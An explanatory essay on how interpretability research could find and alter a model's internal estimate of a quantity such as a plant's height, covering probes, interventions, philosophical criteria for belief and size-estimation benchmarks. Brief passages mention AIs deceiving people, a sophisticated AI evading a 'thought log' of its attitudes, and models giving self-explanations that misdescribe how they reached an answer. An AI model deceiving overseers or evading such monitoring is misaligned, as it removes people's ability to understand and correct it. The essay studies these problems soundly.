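# Finding what an AI model believes about measurable features such as height

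## Why would explaining an AI's answer require knowing what it believes about height?

Interpretability is the study of how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. Some of this work concerns measurable features, which are properties of the thing a model judges, such as a plant's height or the diameter of its trunk. The height a model assigns to a plant when it processes a photograph can be called, for convenience, the model's belief about height. People want to find this belief mostly to explain the model's answers. A feature-based explanation states how an answer would change if the model's belief about one named feature were different. If somebody could read the height estimate from the model's internal workings and alter it, they could report how the answer would have changed had the estimate been higher.

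Peter McCluskey described how explaining an AI's answer depends on knowing what it believes about features such as height in *Require AGI to be Explainable*, a post on his blog Bayesian Investor dated 20 September 2023. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) In his example, a model must classify a photograph of a leather oak, a low, spreading oak from California, as either a bush or a tree. He chose a plant for which either answer is somewhat arbitrary. He then asked GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, which features an explanation should vary. It listed height, trunk diameter, branch structure (one central trunk, or several stems from the ground) and leaf structure. McCluskey had thought of height and species, including species because it helps predict how tall the plant will get. Leather oaks seldom grow taller than 10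 feet (about 3 m). He judged GPT-4's list better than his own, although he had asked only once and had not shown it the photograph.

The list agrees well with foresters' rules of thumb. According to the Missouri Department of Conservation's *Tree, Shrub, and Vine Facts*, trees grow to at least 13 feet (just under 4 m) and typically have one trunk, while shrubs are shorter and usually have several stems, mostly less than 3 inches thick. Utah State University Extension's *What is a Tree?* uses the same thresholds for stem thickness and height at maturity, and notes that no scientific definition separates trees from shrubs. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) draws the line at 4 to 5 m. Rangelands Gateway's *Tree* draws it at 5 m and notes that oaks may grow as either. A survey of definitions on Urban Forestry South found that 8 to 12 feet is the critical range for height, while the cut-offs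 for stem diameter vary more, which suggests that people find height easier to judge. Height is therefore a sensible feature to start with. These definitions disagree about whether a 4 m plant is a tree or a shrub, so anyone who wants to know why a model answered "bush" has to look at the model.

### Pixels, and pictures of pixels

McCluskey starts with a simple standard for a good explanation, which is to pick some inputs and test what happens when their values differ. The naive way to apply this to a photograph is to change one pixel at a time. His blog displays the oak at 768 by 1,024 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the model receives about 2.4 million numbers. A list of how each number affects the answer would be too long to read. It would also be useless, because "the tree score rises slightly if this pixel gets greener" doesn't correspond to anything a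 person thinks about plants.

A saliency map shows the list as a picture, shading each pixel by its influence on the answer. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether people can learn anything from such maps. They trained networks on images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed inside each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on images without captions to establish whether each relied on the picture or the caption. Finally, they showed 50 people maps from two of these networks and asked how important the picture and the caption had been. People correctly judged which mattered more 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

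That was one small experiment with two kinds of map, but the problem seems inherent in such maps. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) write in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that pixel weights can only show which parts of one image mattered. A map that highlighted the whole outline of the oak would fit "it is short", "it has many stems" and "its leaves are small" equally well.

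People can understand an explanation given in terms of features, and they can disagree with it. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) gives an example using photographs of two people's faces, both of which a classifier had labelled "young". Adding glasses changed neither label, but giving the man grey hair changed his to "old".

Generating altered pictures works for hair colour because hair colour is visible in the picture. Height is harder because a photograph of a plant shows the size of its outline in the frame, not its height in metres. The model has to infer the height from something else, such as the apparent distance, a fence post or a guess at the species. If an editor enlarges the outline, the model may take the plant to be nearer rather than taller. If the editor adds a person beside the plant, the model's estimate may jump even though the plant itself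 has not changed. An edited photograph therefore tests the effect of height only if the edit changed the model's estimate of height by a known amount. Checking this requires finding the estimate.

### The model's own account

A language model can answer the question "why did you call it a bush?", but McCluskey rules out asking it as a method. He wants empirical tests of which conditions make the model's answer change. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, includes a small example that shows why one might agree with him. Anthropic's researchers traced how its model Claude adds 36 and 59, and found two calculations running in parallel, one approximating the sum and the other determining the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the standard method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic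 from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help.

There is more systematic evidence for quantities. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to explain their answers by changing the case until they would have answered differently. For example, a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease might reply that it would have rated him low risk at 110. The researchers ran each model on every combination of feature values in small datasets, so they knew exactly where its answers flipped. When the models guessed from age and education whether someone earns over $50,000, 97% of their altered cases flipped the answer, but the changes were larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would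 flip the answer, the models changed too little, and only 36% of the altered cases flipped it. Across all models and datasets, the models found the smallest change that flipped the answer about 3% of the time without being asked for it, and 15% of the time when asked.

When asked to change a house so that its own price estimate would exceed $1.5 million, OpenAI's model o3 returned the biggest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. This is like explaining the answer about the oak by saying that a plant 30 m tall would have counted as a tree, which is true but doesn't show where between 2 m and 30 m the answer changes.

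Those models are more than a year old, and it would be wrong to conclude that self-explanations are worthless. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families rewrite film reviews and sentence pairs so as to flip their own verdicts. Each doubling of model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. (Prompting a model to identify its reasons first made its edits look more like a human's choice of evidence, and did not make them flip the verdict more reliably.) Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, went further and tested 18 models, among them GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They gave an observer, itself a language model, one of the tested model's answers and had it predict the answer to a slightly different case, with and without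 the tested model's explanation. They scored the benefit as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. It came to between 11% and 37%. The models' own explanations also beat those that outside models wrote for the same answers, even when the outside model was stronger, so some self-knowledge probably goes into them. On the other side of the ledger, 5 to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

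A model's account of itself can fairly be treated as a reasonable hypothesis. The claim "I would have said tree if it were taller" may well be right, and the way to test it is to make the model believe the plant is taller and check whether its answer changes to "tree".

Mayne, Kang and colleagues also mention, as a nuisance for their method, an example from earlier work in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. That explanation may be honest, but it doesn't help predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the answer depends on what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. The researchers reasonably designed their test to exclude such cases, since they wanted to measure the explanations and not the model's general knowledge. For the oak, though, the missing number is exactly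 what we need to know, because "I called it a bush because it is short" leaves open how short the model thought it was.

### A 4 m plant that the model calls a bush

Explaining a model's answer requires knowing what height it believes, because we can't tell from the true height alone whether the model misjudged the height or used an odd rule. Suppose a plant with a single trunk is 4 m tall, and the person asking uses the Missouri rule, under which it just qualifies as a tree. Two models both answer "bush". The first believes the plant is 2 m tall, perhaps because nothing in the photograph gave the scale, and its rule for sorting plants may be ordinary. The second correctly believes the plant is 4 m tall but calls it a bush anyway, because its rule is odd.

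Both models saw the same plant, with the same true height, and gave the same answer. Somebody who knew only the true height would conclude that both give height too little weight, but the first model actually misjudged the height. More photographs with a fence post in them might fix the first model but would not help the second. A model can also give the right answer while believing the wrong height, and checking its answers would not reveal that error.

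| Height the model assigns to the 4 m plant | Answer | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | bush | error of perception, ordinary rule |
| 4 m | bush | accurate perception, odd rule |
| 2 m | tree | error of perception, hidden by an odd rule or by another feature |
| 4 m | tree | nothing wrong |

Whether an answer seems odd depends on who is asking. A model that believes a plant is 4 m tall and calls it a "bush" might be applying the 5 m cutoff from the rangeland glossary, which is strict but defensible. Or it might ignore height and go by the leaves. Knowing that the model believes 4 m doesn't distinguish these explanations, but raising the believed height to 6 m would, because the answer would change only if the model were using the 5 m cutoff.

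Something close to the odd rule has turned up in medicine. Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a sight-threatening disease, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 to 4. They found that its score for level 1 was rather sensitive to aneurysms, which doctors associate with a higher level, and that the network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. This looks like a fault in the rule, but an error of perception could have contributed too, because the method measured how the score responds to signs of aneurysms, not how many aneurysms the network had registered in a given eye.

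### Layers, activations and directions

Where would a believed height be? A neural network, the kind of program behind all the models mentioned here, is a chain of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and combines them according to settings that training has fixed, and hands a new list to the next. The photograph goes in as its 2.4 million numbers; at the far end come a score for "bush" and a score for "tree". The activations are the numbers the network computes in between, at a given layer and position, while it processes one input. *FastCAV* (2025) has a compact notation for this. Cut the network $f$ after layer $l$, call the front part $g_l$ and the rest $h_l$, and then

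$$f(x) = h_l(g_l(x)),$$

where $x$ is the photograph and $g_l(x)$ is the list of activations at the cut. Everything that the later layers can use about the plant has to pass through that list (in a plain chain of layers, at least).

Nobody labels the entries in the list of activations. Training sets them to whatever helps the final answer, so there is no reason to expect a particular entry, such as entry 212, to hold the height. Kim and colleagues describe interpretation as a map from a space spanned by the machine's numbers to a space spanned by human concepts. Their own map is very simple. They treat a list of $m$ activations as a point in a space with $m$ dimensions and look for a direction in that space that corresponds to a concept. Moving along a direction changes many activations together in fixed proportion. To find a direction for "striped", they collect pictures of striped things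 and random pictures, record the activations for both, fit a flat boundary that separates the two groups, and take the direction at right angles to the boundary.

An image is either striped or not, but height is measured in metres, so it calls for a predictor that outputs a number (a regression probe). The geometry is the same. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the height in metres was 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. If a photograph of a plant produces the activations (2, 1), the predicted height is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 m. To raise it to 4 m, we move the activations two units along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which gives (3.2, 2.6) and a predicted height of 1.92 + 2.08 = 4 m. We then run the rest of the network on the new activations and see whether "bush" becomes "tree". In symbols, we compare $h_l(a)$ with $h_l(a + \alpha v)$, where $a$ is the original activations, $v$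 is the direction and $\alpha$ is the distance moved. Changing activations during a run to see how the output changes is called an intervention.

### Reading a value and changing it

The toy case uses two abilities that are easy to confuse: reading "2 m" from the activations, and changing the activations so that the rest of the network computes as if the plant were 4 m tall.

Being able to read a height from the activations doesn't guarantee that the height affects the answer. Suppose the later layers of the toy network choose between bush and tree using a different combination, 0.8 times the first activation minus 0.6 times the second. This equals 1 for both (2, 1) and (3.2, 2.6). The height reading doubles from the first pair to the second, but the answer stays the same because the later layers don't use the height. It is also possible to change the answer without being able to read the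 height. Someone who pushes the activations along a direction until the answer flips, but has no reading in metres, can't tell whether they changed the height from 2 m to 4 m or to 40 m, or whether they changed the number of stems instead.

Kim and colleagues stop short of a full change. They compute how fast the score for a class rises at the first tiny step along the direction,

$$S = \nabla h_{l,k}(a) \cdot v,$$

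where $h_{l,k}$ is the score for class $k$. A positive $S$ for "tree" would mean that slightly more height favours "tree". It would not tell anyone whether the answer flips at 4 m, at 5 m or never, and for the oak that is what one wants to know.

Researchers have also replaced one concept with another inside a model. Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, found activity that represented Texas at an intermediate stage, and replaced it with the equivalent activity for California. Claude's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes a similar replacement in an image network. The network had labelled a photograph "driveway" with 69% confidence. After an edit to its internal representation replaced the road with a building, it labelled the photograph "apartment building"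 with 22% confidence. The method learns two directions for each concept, one to detect it and one to alter it.

Both results show that we can explain an answer by changing something inside the model. But both experiments dealt with distinct options, Texas or California in one and a road or no road in the other. To explain the answer about the oak, we would also have to set the model's belief about a height to 4 m and know that we had set it to that value, which neither experiment had to do.

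### Why the search has to be automatic

For a model that only approves loans, an engineer can list the features once (income, debts, missed payments) and work out by hand how to vary each. McCluskey considers this reasonable. It does not work for a general model, which may be asked about an oak and then about a contract, because nobody could prepare the features in advance. He imagines relatively specialised and well-vetted AIs doing most of the explaining for each new model. He used GPT-4's list to show that a machine can propose the features. He still needed an automated way to find what the model being explained believes about them, and wrote that he was "pretty much depending on" its existence.

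Analyzing a model by hand is slow, even for experts. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that understanding what its tools revealed took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words, and the tools captured only a fraction of the computation. Kim and colleagues' method takes less work, since 30 pictures per concept were sometimes enough, but a person still has to choose the concept and collect the pictures.

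McCluskey asks whether the model's answer about the plant might change if someone had recently mentioned Christmas trees or poison oak to it. If so, the earlier conversation might have changed either the height the model believes or the rule it applies. An explanation found in one context may then not hold in another, which adds to the work of explaining the model's answers. McCluskey hopes that requiring developers to document such dependencies would push them to reduce them, but he admits that users often want answers that take context into account.

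### The law behind the example

McCluskey used the oak as an example in an argument about policy. He was looking for an alternative to a pause on AI development, and considered legally requiring developers to make their systems explain their answers. He had little sympathy for one group of supporters of such rules, people who have been refused loans and want something to blame. He was attracted by the likely effect on AI design. Providing explanations should cost developers more for systems that work in inhuman concepts than for systems people can hope to understand, so the requirement would discourage the kind that is harder to keep in line with human intentions. He expected a modest gain in transparency and a lower risk that AIs would deceive people about something important.

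He thought the law would either be too broad, and so obstruct valuable software, or be full of loopholes. He expected endless disputes over what counts as an adequate explanation, and he thought a strong law had no political chance unless something alarming happened first. In a harder example, an AI is asked whether it plans to take over the world. He did not know whether the method was feasible at all for explaining its answer, and he worried that developers would falsely claim to have found the relevant belief. He started out enthusiastic but ended with what he called a "lukewarm endorsement".

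He was more hopeful about the technical premise. His intuition was that finding a model's beliefs about features such as height is "mostly feasible" and highly valuable for AI safety, but he offered no experiment to support it. The premise does not depend on the law, because anyone who wants to test whether a different height would have changed the answer needs the same method.

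## When does something inside a model count as a belief about a quantity?

Someone looking for a model's belief about height can easily find something weaker. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the philosopher David Chalmers, distinguishes detecting which concepts are active in a system from finding its attitudes to propositions. *Height* and *oak* are concepts, while "This oak is 3 m tall" is a proposition, a claim that can be true or false. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Someone who has found the whole proposition must still work out the system's attitude to it. A model planning a hedge may represent a height of 3 m because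 the hedge should grow that tall, without believing that any plant is that tall now.

### Two latents labelled "height"

Neuronpedia, a public website for examining the insides of language models, has examples of the weaker finding. It hosts the results of sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few components (latents) from a large learned dictionary. One of these autoencoders covers layer 7 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and has 131,072 latents. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled one of them "height". This latent is active on about one in 17,000 words or word fragments. It raises the score of the word "height" most, but only slightly more than the scores of fragments such as "icularly" that have no obvious connection with height (0.08 against 0.07).

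A latent at layer 15 has the label "-height". It raises the scores of strings such as "flatten" and ".setdefault", which are programming terms. Web pages set their line spacing with a property called "line-height", so this latent may well respond to code and have nothing to do with how tall anything is.

Even if the label "height" is right, it suggests only that height is the topic. The latent would presumably be active for "the oak is 3 m tall", "the oak is 30 m tall" and "nobody measured the oak's height". A dictionary could in principle have a separate latent for each combination of object and height, but 1,000 kinds of object and 100 heights would need 100,000 latents, most of this dictionary, for a single feature. Chalmers rules out a separate latent for every proposition. He thinks it more plausible that models combine concepts into propositions, and cites 2024 work by Jiahai Feng and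 colleagues, who trained probes to pick out names and countries from a model's activations and another to identify which name went with which country. This let them recover facts such as that Greg lives in Italy. Heights must also be matched to objects, because 3 m might be the height of the oak or of the fence behind it.

### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers proposes building a "thought logger", a system that takes the computational facts about an AI and lists its attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 (a degree of belief of 80%) that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the move. For the oak, an entry might be "judges, with credence 0.8, that the plant in the photograph is between 2 and 3 m tall". He would also like the log to link each judgement to its reasons, so a reader could see that the height estimate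 was based on a fence post.

Filling in such a log requires a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. Chalmers finds two ideas in most philosophical theories of representation. One is information, where a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with under the relevant conditions. The other is use, where a state represents whatever the system's later processing and behaviour treat it as being about. He thinks information works well for perception and less well for abstractions such as democracy, so the height of a visible plant is a favourable case. Use often doesn't settle what a state represents. A state that pushes the answer towards "tree" could equally represent height or trunk diameter, so it helps to apply both criteria.

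Chalmers acknowledges several difficulties with the project, which he expects to take decades. A log of a system's attitudes may be infinite, since a system that believes the oak is 3 m tall arguably also believes that it is under 4 m, under 5 m and so on, so the log would have to include only the active or important ones. Nobody has a complete theory of content. Researchers usually have to train probes for one proposition at a time on cases where the truth is known, and there is no obvious way to extend them from beliefs to goals. A sophisticated AI could also find ways to evade the log.

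### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns the ideas of information and use into experiments and adds a third requirement. In her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

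The test for information is whether somebody can train a probe that predicts the property well on inputs it has not seen. Write $Z$ for the property and $h$ for the activations. The information that they share is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains once the activations are known. Harding assumes a finite set of labels, so to apply this to height we have to cut it into ranges. Suppose plants fall equally often into eight ranges, each 1 m wide. The initial uncertainty is then 3 bits. If a probe always narrows the height down to two equally likely ranges, and the true one is always among them, at most 1 bit remains, so the activations carry at least 2 bits about height. Cutting height up in this way has a drawback, which is that the score takes no account of distance. A probe that is confident of 3 to 4 m when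 the truth is 2 to 3 m does as badly as one equally confident of 7 to 8 m.

Harding tests whether a model uses information about a property by blurring that information, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged, and checking whether performance gets worse in the expected way. In her example from grammar, a model has to continue "the man with the children". If it gave "is" a probability of 99%, blurring whether the subject is singular should shift some of that probability to "are". A switch to "was" would not be evidence that the model had been using the subject's number. Likewise, blurring the information about a plant's height should make the model divide its probability between "bush" and "tree". If it only began to write "shrub" instead of "bush", something other than height would have changed.

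We can test for misrepresentation by moving the activations towards the true value and checking whether the answer improves. If a model called a 4 m plant a bush because it represented the plant as 2 m tall, setting the belief to 4 m should change the answer to "tree".

All this depends on changing only the model's estimate of height, but tall plants tend to have thick trunks. If the intervention also raises the model's estimate of trunk thickness, that may be why the answer changed. Harding requires probes for every other property to give roughly the same readings as before. She admits that nobody can check every property, so in practice the evidence is a matter of degree.

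Several philosophers see no need for the requirement about misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. The requirement seems worth keeping for quantities, because it excludes things that merely carry information. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, which is always true, from representation, which may be false. The oak's height in the image, 400 pixels, carries some information about its real height but can't be wrong about it, whereas an estimate of 2 m for a 4 m plant is wrong.

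### Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria

Harding's criteria apply to components of a system, and she doesn't claim that a component that meets them is a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) address belief in large language models directly in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look for an internal mark by which a model distinguishes true sentences from false ones, and propose four requirements for it: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The mark can meet each requirement to a different degree.

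Accuracy means that the beliefs read from the model should mostly be true on subjects the model ought to know about. For height, one would start with giraffes and famous towers and leave disputed cases for later. Accuracy alone can mislead. In earlier work, the two philosophers took probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model believes sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", and also tested them on negated sentences. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes had not found belief in the truth of a sentence.

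Coherence means that a model's beliefs should be consistent with each other and stay the same when the wording changes. A model that takes the cup to be to the right of the dog should take the dog to be to the left of the cup. Coherence is practical to test because researchers don't need to know where the cup is. But many things other than the model's beliefs are coherent too, including its record of what most Westerners believe.

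Uniformity means that the same method of reading a belief should work across subjects. A probe that reads the height of plants should also work for buildings and people. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for the convenience of whoever reads the belief, and that there is some weak evidence against it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction for truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

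Their version of use is broader than Harding's, which concerns one task at a time. If someone pushes a model's internal mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should become more inclined to recommend a newspaper when asked what to take out in the rain. Likewise, a belief that the oak is 2 m tall should affect whether the model calls it a tree, whether it thinks the oak would fit under a 2.5 m ceiling, and whether it advises taking a ladder to prune it. A state that affected only the choice between "bush" and "tree" might just be a score for how tree-like the oak is. The effect is harder to predict in general, because a model trying to deceive someone about the oak would also do better if it knew the height.

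### An object, a value, a unit and a margin of error

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote about sentences that are true or false. A belief about a quantity has more parts: an object (this oak), a value (3), a unit (metres) and a degree of uncertainty (give or take half a metre). A reading can be wrong about any of them. The unit is easy to overlook because a probe trained on heights in metres outputs metres, whatever scale the model uses. The uncertainty can matter as much as the value. Suppose two models' estimates of the oak's height both follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 m. If the standard deviation is 0.2 m for one model and 1 m for the other, the chance that the oak exceeds 4 m is below one in a million for the first and about 16% for the second. A probe that outputs a single number would give the same reading for both.

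We can apply Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to quantities by treating an estimate of the oak's height as a set of beliefs about whether it is over 1 m tall, over 2 m, over 3 m and so on. The model's confidence must never rise as the height in question increases. If a model were 60% confident that the oak is over 2 m and 70% confident that it is over 3 m, the probability of a height between 2 and 3 m would have to be minus 10%.

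Readings in metres and feet must also agree. If a model has an oak at 3 m (9.8 feet) in one setting and 8 feet (2.4 m) in another, it does not have one settled height for the tree. The two readings need to come from separate runs, one with the conversation in metres and one with it in feet, because a single reading converted from metres to feet will always agree with itself.

Comparisons must be consistent as well. If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. This holds automatically when somebody reads one number for each plant and compares the numbers, so it's only a test if the comparisons themselves are read from the model. A model that takes A to be taller than B, B taller than C, and C taller than A is inconsistent, because no three heights fit all three claims. A model with degrees of belief can still coherently consider each claim more likely than not. At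 most two of the three can be true together, so its degrees of belief in them can add up to at most 200%, which allows 60% confidence in each but not 70%.

Heights also add. A potted tree 1.2 m tall on a table 0.8 m high should reach about 2 m. How close the estimate has to be depends on the uncertainty of the parts. If the standard errors are 0.3 m for the tree and 0.4 m for the table, and are independent, the error of the sum is

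$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5 \text{ m},$$

so an estimate of 2.3 m for the stack is fine and one of 3.5 m is not. If both errors come from misjudging the scale of the same photograph, they add up to 0.7 m. A model might also fail here because it is bad at adding, which would not show that it lacks a belief about the table.

A model that estimated every object at twice its real height could still pass the tests on units, comparisons and stacks, so accuracy needs a separate check. A model could also pass by consistently representing what people would guess, so a good score does not show whether the estimate is the model's own.

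### Stored estimates and computed ones

People believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep. Chalmers calls such a belief dispositional and contrasts it with an occurrent judgement, which is active at a given moment. He suggests that a neural network would encode dispositional attitudes in its weights (the settings fixed by training) and occurrent ones in its activations. A model may have stored in its weights that leather oaks seldom grow taller than 10 feet, but it has to compute the height of a particular oak in a photograph it has never seen.

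A model may not form a belief about a quantity until someone asks about it. For example, it could label a photograph "bush" from the leaves alone and estimate the height only when the next question is "how tall is it?". An estimate of 2 m read from the activations after that question would be real, but it would not explain the earlier answer. To do that, the estimate has to be present while the model is producing the answer "bush".

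Stored estimates raise a different problem, because it is unclear where a model stores a fact. In *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Filan interviewed Hase, an AI researcher, about attempts to find the layer where a language model stores a fact and to edit the fact there. Hase and his colleagues found zero correlation between the layers that a popular tracing method picked out and the layers that were best to edit. Hase tentatively suggests that layers add information gradually to a shared stream, so an edit can work before or after the place where the fact shows up. A fact may also have no single location, as Filan suggested to him. Even a successful edit may affect only some of the model's answers. Chalmers describes a model that researchers had edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It advised flying to Rome to see the tower, but did not complete "Rome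 has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

If an earlier mention of Christmas trees changes a model's estimate for the same oak, on Chalmers's view the model makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. This matters less for explaining a single answer, which requires only the judgement the model made on that occasion.

### Does a language model believe anything?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to attribute beliefs to language models. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they track the truth about many things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Similarly, keeping track of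 heights might help a model predict text about trees. Whether a model actually keeps track of them is an empirical question that its training objective doesn't settle.

A more searching objection is that carrying information is too weak a test for belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that if mental representation consists of carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But Hase gave the example of a wolf's tracks in the snow, from a paper he wrote with the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and others. The tracks carry information about the wolf, but the snow knows nothing. Hase answered that beliefs aim at truth. Filan proposed a simpler difference, that the snow doesn't use the information for anything, and asked why someone who only wants to understand a model should care about more than that. Hase replied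 that it is easier to predict a system from its beliefs and desires if the beliefs track the truth and stay separate from the desires. This is a fair point about height, because an estimate that went up whenever the user seemed to be hoping for a tree would be a poor guide to what the model had inferred from the photograph.

Another view is that only a mind can have beliefs. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat has them, since it represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has a target of 70. To explain why a model called the oak a bush, we only need a state that varies with the plant's apparent height, can be wrong about it, and affects the answer in the way a height should. Calling this state an estimate instead of a belief wouldn't change the experiments.

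The reply assumes that such a state exists. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that language models may have nothing that meets their criteria, and think it would then not be very useful to describe the models as having beliefs. A model may also lack such a state for height in a particular case. If it sorts plants by their leaves and never estimates their height, the question of how tall it took the oak to be has no answer.

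## Do models give steady and accurate estimates of height when asked?

The easiest way to find out what height a model assigns to a plant is to ask it. The height it states is its expressed value, as distinct from a value read from its activations. Expressed values are worth collecting before searching inside the model. If the height a model gives for the same oak changes with the wording or the unit, the model fails the consistency tests for belief, and there may be no single estimate for a probe to find.

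A model's answers alone can't settle what it believes about height. A model with one firm estimate might still misstate it when the question is worded in an unfamiliar way, and a model that answers "2 m" about every oak would be steady but usually wrong.

### Larger or smaller?

Early tests mostly had language models trained only on text compare the sizes of things. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) had models fill the blank in sentences such as "The size of a nail is usually much ___ than the size of a house" with "larger" or "smaller". The large version of RoBERTa, a model from Facebook, was right 84% of the time without any training on the task. The other four models scored between 50% and 56%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers tried several phrasings and kept the one that worked best on average, so even the 84% depends on a favourable wording.

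The researchers also printed RoBERTa's answers for eight objects, from a nail to the sun, with each pair in both orders. For 9 of the 28 pairs, the two answers contradicted each other. For example, one answer was that a laptop is larger than a table, and the other was that a table is larger than a laptop. The same model compared people's ages with 98% accuracy, but when the researchers put numbers typical of ages into a sentence about years of birth, accuracy fell to 12%. The model seems to have compared the numbers without using the words around them.

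*PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) tested height indirectly. In one question, four balls fall from the heights of, for example, a book, a table, a house and a mountain, and the model picks the one that takes longest to land. Similar questions covered mass and circumference. The researchers then replaced "longest" with "shortest", because anyone who knows the order of the heights can answer both versions. Seventeen general-purpose models averaged 36.5% on mass, 28.6% on height and 25.2% on circumference, where guessing gives 25%. This swap changed their accuracy on height by 16 points on average. A model with extra training in answering questions did best on height, at 55%, but had the largest gap between the two versions, at 46 points.

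Larger models were not necessarily more accurate about height. *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models gave a higher probability to a true comparison, such as a coin being smaller than a table, than to its opposite. The models included Meta's OPT series, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (weights). As OPT models grew, their accuracy rose from 46% to 59% on size and also improved on colour, but went from 57% to 56% on height. The text-reading part of BLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, scored 70% on height with less than a thousandth as many parameters as the largest OPT model. Perhaps models can learn things about height from pictures that people rarely write down.

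*POSQA* (Shu, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest evidence of how wording affects accuracy. Its 12,000 questions compare the sizes of 92 things, from a proton to the universe. Half are worded "Is A bigger than B?" and half "Which one is bigger between A and B?". OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 52% on the first form and 69% on the second. The gap was smaller for the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 69% and 73%. On a sample of 100 questions, ChatGPT scored 77%, while people who could not look anything up scored 88%.

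Shu and colleagues also stated the sizes of both objects in the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 90% on both forms when the sizes were true, but 38% and 29% when they were swapped. They took this as a sign that models are easily deceived. That seems a little harsh, since a person given false figures and then asked about them may well answer from those figures without believing them. Still, the effect makes beliefs harder to measure, because a height mentioned earlier in a conversation could determine the answer, much as McCluskey feared that a mention of Christmas trees might.

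### Oaks in general and this oak

All these questions were about kinds of things, whereas McCluskey's example requires an estimate for a particular thing. A botanist can say how tall leather oaks grow without seeing one, but has to look at a particular oak to say how tall it is.

Knowing what kind of object it is looking at is nearly enough for a model to estimate height well when objects of that kind are all about the same size. If all microwaves were between 25 and 35 cm tall, an estimate of 30 cm would never be more than 20% off. But photographs of leather oaks might show anything from a 30 cm seedling to a 3 m shrub, and an estimate of 1.5 m would be five times the seedling's height and half the shrub's. A test built on household objects can therefore overstate how well a model would estimate the heights of plants.

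Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026), in *Ill-Posed by Design*, tested how well models can estimate an object's size from knowing what kind of object it is. They photographed 70 ordinary scenes, measured objects in them with a tape, and wrote 331 questions such as "How tall is this microwave?", to be answered in centimetres. Twelve open-weight models (models anyone can download) answered the questions with and without the photographs. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 answered them without the photographs, and one person estimated every dimension from the photographs.

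| | Within 10% of the truth, with photograph | Within 10%, no photograph | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 39.3% | – | 6.5 cm |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | – | 36.9% | 9.5 cm (no photograph) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 30.8% | 24.8% | 10.3 cm (with photograph) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 30.8% | 20.8% | 10.9 cm (with photograph) |
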